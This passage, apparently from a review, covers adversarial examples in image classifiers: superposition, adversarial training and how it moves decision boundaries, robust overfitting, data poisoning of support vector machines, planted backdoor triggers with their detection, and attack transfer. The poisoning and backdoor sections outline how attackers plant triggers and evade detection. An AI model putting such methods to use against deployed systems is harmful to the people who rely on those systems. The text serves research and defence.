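Real attackers change pixels, so they can only nudge a later layer's activations in ways that the earlier layers allow. Experiments are needed to find out whether the overlaps in a real network are large enough, and easy enough to reach from the pixels, for an attack to work.

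### A task with a known correct answer

Stevinson and colleagues used an artificial task in which they could calculate whether a perturbation had changed the true class, which nobody can do with photographs. Each of k classes has its own group of inputs, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. Input values are between 0 and 1, and most are zero. The network has two linear layers. The first compresses the input to m numbers, h = Wₑx, where m is smaller than k. The second computes the logit of each class c as w_c · h. The trained networks were more than 95% accurate. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's label but not the correct label, which they recalculated from the perturbed inputs.

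Suppose the attacker wants class t to overtake class s. In the space of representations, the boundary between them is the flat surface where (w_t − w_s) · h = 0, and w_t − w_s is perpendicular to it. A perturbation δ moves h by Wₑδ, so the gap between the two logits changes by

(w_t − w_s)ᵀWₑδ

For a fixed L2 length, this change is largest when δ points in the direction

Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The attacker therefore uses the first layer's weights to map the direction perpendicular to the boundary, w_t − w_s, back to the inputs. If input i moves the representation in direction vᵢ, the best change to that input is proportional to vᵢ · (w_t − w_s), which can be large even for an input that belongs to neither class.

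A three-class arrangement that Stevinson and colleagues use shows how this works. Suppose each class has one input value, and the network uses the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71) both to encode the classes and to compute their logits. An input with values 0.5, 0.6 and 0 belongs to class 2, and its logits are 0.50, 0.60 and −0.07. Raising the third value to 0.1 changes the logits to 0.57, 0.53 and 0.03. The network now outputs class 1, although class 2 still has the largest input value. If the third direction were (0.71, 0.71) instead, raising the third value would raise the first two logits equally and couldn't reverse their order. Both arrangements compress three classes into the same plane, so the attack depends on the angles between the directions as well as the amount of compression.

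Stevinson and colleagues then ran projected gradient descent on trained networks and compared its perturbations with those the formula predicted. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of about zero. Adding a ReLU after the second layer made almost no difference.

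In a linear network, the gradient of the gap between two logits is Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s) everywhere. A gradient attack should therefore find this direction whether or not the classes overlap, which makes the match less surprising. Attacks without access to gradients matched this direction less closely. On the largest network, with a smaller budget, the similarity was 0.97 for projected gradient descent, 0.79 for a method that estimates the gradient from the scores, and 0.55 for Square Attack.

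### Removing the compression

Varying superposition gives better evidence that it matters. When Stevinson and colleagues set m equal to k, the network learned perpendicular class directions, and all 1,000 attacks failed at every budget they tried. With perpendicular directions, each logit depends only on its own class's inputs, so an attacker can change the predicted label only by giving another class the largest sum, which also changes the correct label.

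Increasing the compression made the networks steadily more vulnerable to attack. With two dimensions and an attack budget of 0.2, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because a network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, compared with 11.1% for the one with eight classes in two dimensions.

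In a further test, they kept one class's direction perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged, as the formula predicts.

These experiments show that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable in this task. But the task was designed to have a perfect linear solution once m equals k. The same isn't true of photographs, where a network without superposition could still rely on fragile patterns in the pixels.

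### When two networks arrange features alike

The formula also predicts when an attack on one network will fool another. If the second network's representation is a rotated copy of the first, with rotation matrix Q, its best attack direction is

(QWₑ)ᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The rotation cancels because QᵀQ is the identity. So networks whose features overlap in the same way have the same best attacks, even if no individual activation means the same thing in both.

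Stevinson and colleagues controlled the arrangement through the training data. When inputs for different classes were independent, networks trained from different random starts settled on different arrangements. When classes were paired, so that a class's inputs tended to be active along with its partner's, the arrangements became somewhat more alike. When the classes formed a ring and neighbours were often active together, nearly every network settled on the same arrangement. For seven classes in two dimensions, attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time with independent inputs, 33% with pairs and 98% with the ring.

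Only the correlations in the data changed between the 5% and 98% results, while the architecture and the task stayed the same. This means the data can affect transfer even if the perturbation, unlike a non-robust feature, contains no real clue to the wrong class.

### Vision transformers with a narrow layer

To test whether any of this holds for images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow linear layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack they computed two profiles. The first was how much the perturbation pushed each class's logit, estimated from the gradients at the pixels. The second was the overlap of each class's direction with w_t − w_s, which depends only on the final weights. They correlated the two profiles across all classes except s and t, whose signs the attack fixes by definition.

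The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, averaged over five random starts. Average overlap is the mean absolute cosine similarity between class directions. The attacks had an L∞ budget of 2/255.

| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap | Correlation of profiles | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
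| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

When the layer is narrow, an attack that turns a truck into a car also shifts the logits of classes such as horse and ship, in a pattern that can be predicted from the final weights. The pattern fades as the layer widens. The correlation fell less on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, from 0.61 to 0.34. ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer, a design with neither convolutions nor attention, showed the same trend on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-50 kept at least 94.5% accuracy at every width, so the trend doesn't depend on the narrow layer making the classifier inaccurate.

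Part of the correlation follows from the design. The final layer is linear, so a perturbation's estimated effect on each logit is the dot product of that class's direction and the shift in h. The two profiles agree exactly if the attack moves h perpendicular to the boundary. In a two-dimensional layer, any shift that raises t relative to s is within 90 degrees of that perpendicular direction and can deviate from it along only one other dimension.

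The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. Widening the layer from two to ten dimensions reduced the average overlap by four fifths, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. Of the images that the network got right before the attack, the share it still got right under attack fell from about 20% to 15%. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images did rise with width, so Stevinson and colleagues cite the nearly flat accuracy under attack as evidence that the vulnerability isn't simply a lack of capacity. But the results also imply that removing most of the overlap in the final layer does little to protect the network. As Stevinson and colleagues also point out, attackers use whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, so removing one may only lead them to use another.

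Overlap can also matter without an artificial narrow layer, though Stevinson and colleagues found only a faint effect in an ordinary vision transformer until they strengthened weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. With the weight decay of 0.1 used in their other experiments, 29 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, and the correlation was 0.14. With a weight decay of 2.0, the number of dimensions fell to 6 and the correlation rose to 0.79.

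The arrangement of classes also depends on training. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 consistently put similar classes, such as cat and dog, close together across different random starting weights. A transformer first trained on millions of ImageNet photographs classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly after fine-tuning, and its class directions were evenly spaced in an order that varied from run to run. If the final layer determined how well attacks transfer, they should transfer poorly between networks whose class order differs in this way.

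### Changing superposition, and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis asked whether superposition and robustness cause each other. They used a model from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which compresses a list of features and tries to reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

In their version, x has 100 features and the compressed layer has 20 dimensions. The rarer each feature is, the more features the model fits into those dimensions. The original paper found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. It was cautious about extending this to practical networks because there were already convincing explanations that didn't involve superposition.

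Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these models on data with different levels of sparsity and attacked them with L2 perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Models with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, but the arrangement of the features also mattered. Models that paired features in opposite directions along the same dimension were an exception, because when one feature in a pair is active, it pushes the other's readout below zero, and the ReLU removes the error.

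They then made models more robust by training them on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These models encoded fewer features per dimension. In the example they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary model as in the robust one. Many robust models also resisted attacks better than expected from their level of superposition.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a model drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack into the network. He gave 30 of the 100 features large values and the other 70 small ones. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels he tested, including two at which the ordinary model dropped none. This result was close to guaranteed, because the small features never exceed 0.2, while the attack budget is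 about 1, a tenth of the average input length. An attacker could erase or invent any small feature, so the model had little to gain from encoding them.

In real networks, the evidence runs in one direction only. Nobody has a way to set the level of superposition in a trained image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis couldn't test whether reducing it improves robustness. They could only compare ResNet18s that other researchers had adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. (The layer widths they list, 256 to 2,048, are those of the larger ResNet-50, so either the widths or the name may be a slip.)

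Gorton and Lewis couldn't measure superposition directly either, because no one knows a real network's full list of features. Instead they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. More superposition should make this approximation less accurate. For a given number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause. Another possible cause is that a few strong features account for most of the variation in a robust network's activations. An autoencoder would then do well whether or not the features overlapped.

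The autoencoders also made it possible to count active features. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary image activated 126 features on average, and an image attacked with projected gradient descent, an iterative method, activated 351. An image attacked in one step activated 128, although the one-step attack had activated more features than the iterative one in the first layer. The increase under the iterative attack fits the idea that interference builds up with depth. However, the autoencoders were trained on ordinary images, so they may need more features to describe any unfamiliar activation.

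Stevinson and colleagues tested part of this concern on a large vision transformer. One layer at a time, they replaced the activations of attacked images with an autoencoder's reconstructions of them. Accuracy stayed between 1% and 11%, so the reconstructions kept most of what made the attack work.

### A result in the opposite direction

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the same prediction with a different measure and got mixed results. They also began with a sparse autoencoder, but looked at how evenly a layer uses the autoencoder's directions. If direction i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activation, the number of effective features is

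F = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Four directions with equal shares give F = 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the level of superposition, and values above 1 mean features have to share neurons. In toy models, where the true value is known, the measure correlated with it at 0.94.

Adversarial training made networks more robust whether it raised or lowered F, their number of effective features. F rose in networks with capacity to spare on simple tasks and fell in small networks or those with difficult tasks. Bereska and colleagues found this split in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18, on datasets that included MNIST and CIFAR-10. They concluded that it contradicts the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability.

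The two sets of results may be compatible. ImageNet is a hard task for a network as small as ResNet18, so Bereska and colleagues' account would also predict a reduction in superposition there. But if a network can become more robust while its superposition increases, the total amount of superposition can't determine robustness. A version of the hypothesis based on which features overlap could still be true, and Gorton and Lewis, as well as Stevinson and colleagues, lean towards such a version. Testing it is harder because it requires knowing what the features are.

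### Directions shared between attacks

Mikriukov and colleagues decomposed the shift in activations that an attack causes in a late layer, without relying on any theory of superposition. In ResNet50 attacked with projected gradient descent, about 3% of the components accounted for half the variance of the shift, and 24% accounted for 90%. The difference in activations between two ordinary photographs may be just as concentrated, so we would need the same figures for that difference to judge whether attacks are unusual in this respect.

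In a more informative experiment, they extracted three main directions from the shift and moved an unperturbed image's activations along one direction at a time. Typically, one or two of the three directions were each enough to make the network choose the attacker's target class, though the change came more slowly than with the full shift. Another direction often strengthened the original class instead.

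For a given target class, these directions were similar across attack methods and starting classes. Attacks that made ResNet50 classify trucks, zebras or oranges as taxis pushed its activations in largely the same directions. We would expect some similarity from Stevinson and colleagues' formula, because w_t in w_t − w_s is the same whatever the starting class. But Mikriukov and colleagues' method for extracting the directions keeps only increases in activation. It may have discarded the part of the shift that reduces evidence for the starting class, and so made attacks from different classes look more alike than they are.

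### How much does superposition explain?

Gorton and Lewis suspect that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, although they acknowledge that their experiments can't measure its share.

Packing features together can't be a necessary cause of a successful attack. The logistic regression in the first section has no hidden layer and computes a single score, so it has no set of features to pack together. The gradient sign method still made it misclassify almost every digit.

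There is also no good evidence that overlap between features is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability in ordinary image classifiers. A standard ResNet-50 scores the ten CIFAR-10 classes from 2,048 numbers, which leaves ample room for perpendicular class directions, yet its decision boundary still lies very close to ordinary images. Supporters of the hypothesis can reply that the earlier layers encode far more than ten features, many of which may overlap. That could well be true, but researchers have directly controlled the overlap only in toy models or in the last layer of a network.

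The hypothesis is most plausible for networks that must distinguish many outputs in few dimensions, such as ImageNet classifiers and language models. Unlike the older explanations, it predicts that two such networks with the same accuracy and equally close boundaries should be vulnerable to different perturbations if their features overlap differently, and that someone who knew the overlaps could tell in advance which perturbations would work.

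## How do adversarial training and poisoned data move the boundary?

The training examples determine a network's weights, and the weights determine where its decision boundary lies, so anyone who can change the examples can move the boundary. Defenders use adversarial training to push it away from ordinary inputs, while attackers poison the training data to move it where they want.

### One update of adversarial training

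Adversarial training solves the nested problem from the first section. It looks for the weights that minimise the average of the largest loss an attacker can cause within the budget.

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. For each update, the program takes a batch of images, moves each one to a random point within the budget, and runs seven steps of projected gradient descent against the current weights. It then takes a gradient step on the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, without using the loss on the originals.

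Each weight update in this procedure treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation for an image depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked with seven steps, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training. Mądry and colleagues also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images. The runs ended at points far apart but with nearly the same loss, so a single run is a reasonable approximation of the worst case.

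At this budget, networks trained on one-step perturbations learned to handle those but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Researchers now call this kind of sudden loss of robustness catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links it to a badly distorted boundary. Where the boundary is distorted, some attacks produce images that don't fool the network. Training on those images distorts the boundary further, which produces more of them.

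### Some images gain distance and others lose it

Adversarial training with cross-entropy concentrates each update on images that the attack has moved deep into a wrong region. Each attacked image affects the correct class's logit with a weight of one minus the probability the model gives that class. The weight is 0.99 if the probability has fallen to 0.01, but only 0.1 if it is still 0.9.

The model uses the same weights for all images, though, so an update made for one image also moves the boundary near others. In a linear classifier, sliding the boundary 0.1 away from one class brings it 0.1 closer to the other. A deep network can bend its boundary to avoid some of these conflicts, but not necessarily all of them.

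Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how often they occur. Let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to an image, F the gap between the correct logit and its highest rival, and θ′ the rate at which training changes the weights. The image's margin then grows at the rate

( ∇_θF(x̂) · θ′ ) / ‖∇ₓF(x̂)‖∗

The numerator is the rate at which the gap at x̂ rises from zero. The denominator, the dual norm of the input gradient, converts that rise into a distance. For example, if an update raises the gap at x̂ by 0.02 and the gradient there has an L1 norm of 10, the boundary moves about 0.002 farther away in the L∞ norm, or half a step on the 8-bit scale. If the gap at x̂ falls instead, the boundary moves closer.

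Xu and colleagues applied one update of adversarial training to two partly trained ResNet-18s. The first had received only ordinary training and had no robustness, and the second already classified 42% of images correctly under attack. The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the images with margins below 8/255 in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the update was computed from those images. They measured only one batch per network, so the result doesn't show whether the boundary keeps moving closer to the same images.

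*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) tracks the boundary over many epochs (passes through the training data), using artificial two-dimensional data. The boundary shifted back and forth between epochs, and at the 27th it separated some points from the rest of their class.

To reduce the conflicts, Xu and colleagues designed a training method, DyART, that gives priority to the smallest margins. Among images with margins below 4/255, it roughly halved the share whose margins shrank in one update of the ordinarily trained network, from 29.2% to 15.3%. The benefit after full training was modest. On a larger WideResNet, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 54.69% with DyART and 53.20% with plain adversarial training. At 16/255, twice the usual perturbation size, it was 20.79% with DyART and 16.12% with plain adversarial training. Conflicting movements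 may therefore be a small part of what limits robustness, though the two measurements come from different networks.

### Does a flatter boundary cause robustness?

Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the boundary as well as moving it. The flattening might cause the robustness or only accompany it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) tried to find out which by flattening networks directly, in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*.

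They began with a calculation. Suppose the loss near an image is well described by its gradient g and its second derivatives, and has to rise by c before the label changes. If the loss curves upwards by at most ν in any direction, the smallest successful perturbation has an L2 length of at least

( ‖g‖ / ν ) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

With c and ‖g‖ both equal to 1, this length is 1 when the loss has no curvature, 0.5 when ν is 4 and 0.33 when ν is 12. An upward curve makes the loss rise faster than the gradient predicts, so the attacker needs a smaller change to reach the boundary.

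Their method, CURE, penalises this curvature. It takes a short step of length h from the image along the sign of the gradient, written z after scaling to length one, and adds to the training loss a multiple of

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

The penalty is zero if the gradient doesn't change along the step. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on attacked images, whereas CURE only penalizes changes in the gradient near the ordinary ones. CURE was applied for 20 epochs to networks that had already been trained in the ordinary way. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with and without a 20-step attack at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

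| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no attack | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attack | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, no attack | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attack | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE reached four fifths to nine tenths of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, though the comparison is approximate because the last column comes from Mądry and colleagues' own networks. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, CURE raised accuracy under a 10-step attack from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with a reported 33% for adversarial training.

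A penalty on gradients could have hidden them from the attacker, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for this on the WideResNet. Accuracy was 41.1% under a 100-step attack and 44.5% under an attack that doesn't use gradients, so the penalty seems unlikely to have hidden them.

The experiment gives good evidence that a less curved loss is a cause of robustness, but weaker evidence that a less curved boundary is. CURE penalises the curvature of the loss, and shrinking all the logits can reduce that curvature without moving the boundary. The boundary did move here, since attacks failed that had succeeded before. But the penalty may also have shortened the gradient of the logit gap relative to the gap itself, which would push the boundary away from the inputs even if its shape stayed the same. The paper's evidence that adversarial training flattened the boundary itself consists of cross-sections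 from before and after that training.

Flattening also makes attacks easier to find. In a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, a one-step attack at 4/255 left 38.0% of images correctly classified, and a 20-step attack left 0.2%. After fine-tuning on attacked images, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The fine-tuned network has fewer adversarial examples within the budget, but the one-step attack finds most of those that remain.

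Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a robust boundary has to be more complicated, because it must separate whole boxes around the images and not just the images themselves. A straight line may pass between two sets of points and still cut through the boxes around them. Their smallest MNIST network learned to classify digits in ordinary training, but under adversarial training it gave every image the same label. The two descriptions are compatible if the boundary is flat over distances comparable to the budget and bends over the longer distances between images.

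### Which directions gain the most

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured margins separately for different groups of directions. They wrote each image as a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies, which vary slowly across the image, to high frequencies, which alternate from pixel to pixel. For each range of frequencies, they used DeepFool to find the smallest perturbation that crossed the boundary using only those patterns.

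In normally trained MNIST and ImageNet networks, the boundary was close along coarse patterns and far along fine ones. In a CIFAR-10 network, the distances were more even. To find out whether the data or the architecture was responsible, researchers swapped the coarse and fine patterns in every image and trained new networks. The distances on MNIST and ImageNet swapped too, though not perfectly, so the boundary is close along whichever directions carry information about the class.

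They also removed the fine patterns from the CIFAR-10 training images. After training on these filtered images, the boundary moved farther from the images along the directions of the removed patterns, and accuracy on the original test images fell by about three percentage points. A network trained on the original images classified only 27.45% of the filtered ones correctly, because it relied on detail that people barely notice.

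Adversarial training enlarged the margins in every group, most of all along the fine patterns. This is surprising because the perturbations used to train the CIFAR-10 network consisted almost entirely of coarse patterns.

An artificial task with 100 dimensions reproduced the effect. The classes differed slightly along one direction, where a flat boundary could separate them. They also alternated in stripes along a second, perpendicular direction, where separating them required a folded boundary. When the difference along the first direction was below 0.2, the networks separated the classes using only the stripes. Above 0.5, they switched abruptly to the flat boundary and no longer used the stripes. Moving the training points slightly in one direction therefore changed the boundary in the other. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training tends to connect examples of a class by straight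 paths, and that it switches to such a solution as soon as it can reach one.

On their account, adversarial training hides some patterns from the network and so changes which others it uses. This fits Gorton and Lewis's finding that adversarially trained models encode fewer features.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unmodified images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Part of this drop may be unavoidable. In the invented two-coordinate problem from the section on explanations, the second coordinate identifies the class almost perfectly, but its class averages are only 0.2 apart. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.2 can swap those averages, which reduces the most accurate classifier's accuracy from nearly 100% to nearly zero. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right 84%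 of the time without an attack and about 79% under attack. No training method could produce a classifier that has the full accuracy of the second coordinate and still withstands that attacker.

Real networks haven't reached any such limit. The ordinary accuracy of Xu and colleagues' method rose from 85.55% to 93.69% with additional images from a generative model, and its accuracy at 8/255 rose from 54.69% to 63.89%. *Robust Alignment* (2026) attributes some of the loss of ordinary accuracy to treating all training images alike. Changing the strength of the perturbations for images near the boundary altered ordinary accuracy but barely affected robustness. Weakening the perturbations for the other images seriously reduced robustness.

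### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks usually keep improving on new images, or at least don't get worse, during long training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that long adversarial training can make networks worse on attacked test images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the error rate on these images fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update). It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet at 4/255, the error rate rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. The boundary probably keeps moving away from the training images while moving back towards images the network hasn't seen.

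The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Plain adversarial training with early stopping matched TRADES, a newer method whose reported error rate of 43.4% had looked like a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties and several ways of altering the training images, but none worked better than stopping early. Adding unlabelled images sometimes worked better, but the results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

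*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is milder with a perturbation budget of 2/255 than with larger budgets up to 8/255. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that activation functions with less curvature largely prevent it.

### Attacks that the training did not include

The protection from adversarial training drops quickly once perturbations exceed the maximum size used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with perturbations of up to 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply just past that value. In Xu and colleagues' tests, accuracy with plain adversarial training fell from 53.20% at 8/255 to 32.94% at 12/255.

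Adversarial training against one norm can give some protection against attacks in another. In *Not So Robust after All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024) attacked three ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.03. The attack succeeded on 96% of images for the ordinary network, 44% for the one trained against L∞ perturbations and 52% for the one trained against L2 perturbations. Training against L2 therefore gave most of the protection that training against L∞ did.

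Garaev and colleagues nevertheless emphasise the failures and warn that L∞ attacks are much harder to resist. Much of that difference comes from the budgets. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.03 produces a perturbation of L2 length 1.66, more than six times the L2 budget of 0.25 they compared it with. Their most dramatic result, accuracy of about 5% to 6% under a multi-step attack, used an L∞ budget of 0.25 (64 steps on the 8-bit scale), far larger than anything either network had trained for.

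They also used DeepFool to measure the average L2 distance to the boundary:

| Network | Ordinary training | L2 adversarial training | L∞ adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 1.37 | 1.18 |

Garaev and colleagues conclude that L∞ training brings the boundary closer, but only the ResNet-18 result supports this, and the ResNet-50 result shows the reverse. The L∞-trained ResNet-18 also kept 57% accuracy under an L∞ attack that left an ordinarily trained one with 7%, which is hard to reconcile with a closer boundary. Garaev and colleagues also question whether the measuring method is reliable.

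The table can't isolate the effect of architecture either, because the ResNet-50s were trained against a 20-step attack and the ResNet-18s against a 5-step one. Few before-and-after measurements compare architectures, and those that do tend to stay within one family. Paiton and colleagues concluded in 2026, from two residual designs, that training matters more than architecture. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' main results cover three convolutional networks, but each on a different dataset.

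### Moving the boundary with a few bad examples

A poisoning attacker can exploit the same sensitivity to training examples. Suppose a spam filter gives each message a single score and places its boundary halfway between the average scores of the harmless and spam training messages. There are ten of each, with averages of −1 and 1, so the boundary is at 0. The attacker adds two messages that score 5 and are labeled "harmless". The harmless average rises to 0, and the boundary moves to 0.5.

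A spam message with a score of 0.3 now gets through unaltered. One with a score of 0.8 is still classified as spam, but its margin has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.3, so a test-time attack needs a smaller change to get it through. Harmless messages are now less likely to be marked as spam.

A support vector machine is harder to move with extreme examples, because its training method caps the pull of any single point. The attacker has to choose the position of a bad example with care. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, treated this as an optimisation problem:

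maximise over x_p the validation loss of θ*, where θ* is the result of training on the original data plus x_p with a wrong label

Adversarial training computes each perturbation from the current weights, whereas data poisoning changes the weights through the attacker's example. The attacker therefore has to predict how retraining will move the boundary. For a support vector machine, the conditions that define the best boundary give the rate at which it shifts as the poisoned example x_p moves, so the attacker can adjust x_p by gradient ascent.

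Biggio and his co-authors tested the method on linear classifiers trained on 100 images to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits, such as 7s and 1s. A single poisoned image raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. Mislabelling an ordinary digit, the starting point for the attack, did much less harm. One image in a hundred is a large share of a training set by modern standards, and a linear boundary can't move in one place without also moving elsewhere.

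Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, replaced 100 of its training images with adversarial versions under their correct labels, and trained it a little further. Its test accuracy stayed at 90%. Near those 100 images, the boundary moved much farther away in the direction of the original perturbations, while it changed far less near 1,000 other images. The study was about training, not poisoning, but it suggests that a few altered examples can reshape a deep network's boundary locally without any visible loss of accuracy. To affect unseen inputs, an attacker needs the poisoned examples to have something in common with them.

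### A planted trigger

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds the shared element to the training data. Suppose an attacker pastes the same 4 × 4 patch of bright pixels onto some training images from every class and labels them all "ship". The patch predicts the label perfectly, so the network learns to use it. Images without the patch keep their usual labels, and accuracy on such images barely changes. But adding the patch to almost any image now moves that image into the "ship" region.

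The trigger's route is unusual because it changes few pixels and works for nearly every image, but it is not short in L2 distance. The patch covers 48 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and may change each by up to 1, so its L2 length can reach 6.9. The nearest boundary of an ordinarily trained network is a little over 0.1 away.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) built a detection method, *Neural Cleanse*, on this assumption. For each class t, it searches for a mask m, which marks the pixels to replace, and a pattern p to put there:

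minimise the average of L(θ, (1 − m)·x + m·p, t) over many images x, plus λ‖m‖₁

The first term rewards a patch that sends every image to class t, and the second rewards a small patch. If nine classes need patches of about 60 pixels and the tenth needs one of only 12, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor. The method flagged the infected networks in the paper's main tests.

Later attackers designed triggers that don't fit the assumption. WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp of the whole image as its trigger, so there is no small patch to find. In *Demon in the Variant* (2021), Tang and colleagues planted a trigger that works only on images from one chosen class. They also added the trigger to training images from other classes but kept the correct labels, which taught the network to ignore it there. The trigger then creates a short route across the boundary to the target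 class only from the chosen class's region, so a search for a patch that works on every image misses it.

Short routes can also exist in unpoisoned networks. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown and colleagues made a printed sticker that caused ordinary ImageNet classifiers to label a wide range of scenes "toaster". If one class in a clean network is much easier to reach this way than the others, a search for small masks may flag it by mistake.

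## Why does an attack made for one model often fool another?

An attacker who can't poison a model's training data or inspect the trained model can still build a perturbation on a substitute model and try it on the target. The perturbation often fools the target too, even when the two models have different architectures or were trained on different examples.

Suppose the target's boundary is flat near an image and lies at a distance m. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the shortest route to that boundary. A perturbation of length L then covers a distance Lc along the route, so it crosses the boundary when

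Lc > m

If m is 0.4, a perturbation of length 1 needs a cosine above 0.4, but one of length 4 only needs a cosine above 0.1. An attack may therefore transfer because the two models are weak in similar directions, because the target's boundary is very close, or because the perturbation is long, and a transfer rate does not separate these causes.

### What a transfer rate measures

*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) defines the transfer rate as one minus the target's accuracy on the attacked inputs. This also counts ordinary mistakes, so a target with 90% accuracy would show 10% transfer even if the perturbations did nothing. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by counting only inputs that both models classified correctly before the attack and that fooled the source model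 after it.

The length of the perturbation matters at least as much. *FlyHack* (2026) compares 50 models of the fly's visual system, whose wiring follows a map of real neurons, with a few convolutional networks. When each perturbation was only as large as its source model required, 15% transferred between fly models and 29% between convolutional networks of the same size. With one fixed budget for every source, the rates were 61% and 50%, so the order reversed. (The convolutional figures rest on only 24 outcomes.)

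Allowing large changes to the image can also make transfer look more common than it is. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, point out that many studies allow an L∞ change of 16/255 and count any wrong label as a success. A change that large may damage the image enough to lower every model's accuracy, even if the models share no weakness. The researchers prefer a limit of 4/255, or attacks that must produce one particular wrong label. When targets differ in robustness, they also divide the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the target. A transfer rate of 20% becomes 80% if direct attacks succeed 25% of the time, but stays at 20% if they always succeed.

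### Five kinds of classifier

The early experiments allowed attacks to make large changes to the inputs. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained five kinds of classifier on MNIST digits: neural networks, logistic regressions, support vector machines, decision trees (which apply a series of yes-or-no tests) and nearest-neighbour classifiers (which copy the labels of the most similar training images).

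They first trained five copies of each kind of model on separate sets of 10,000 digits and tested each copy on attacks made for the others. Logistic regressions misclassified over 94% of the digits perturbed for another logistic regression, and neural networks misclassified at least 49% of those perturbed for another neural network. Transfer was weaker within the other three kinds.

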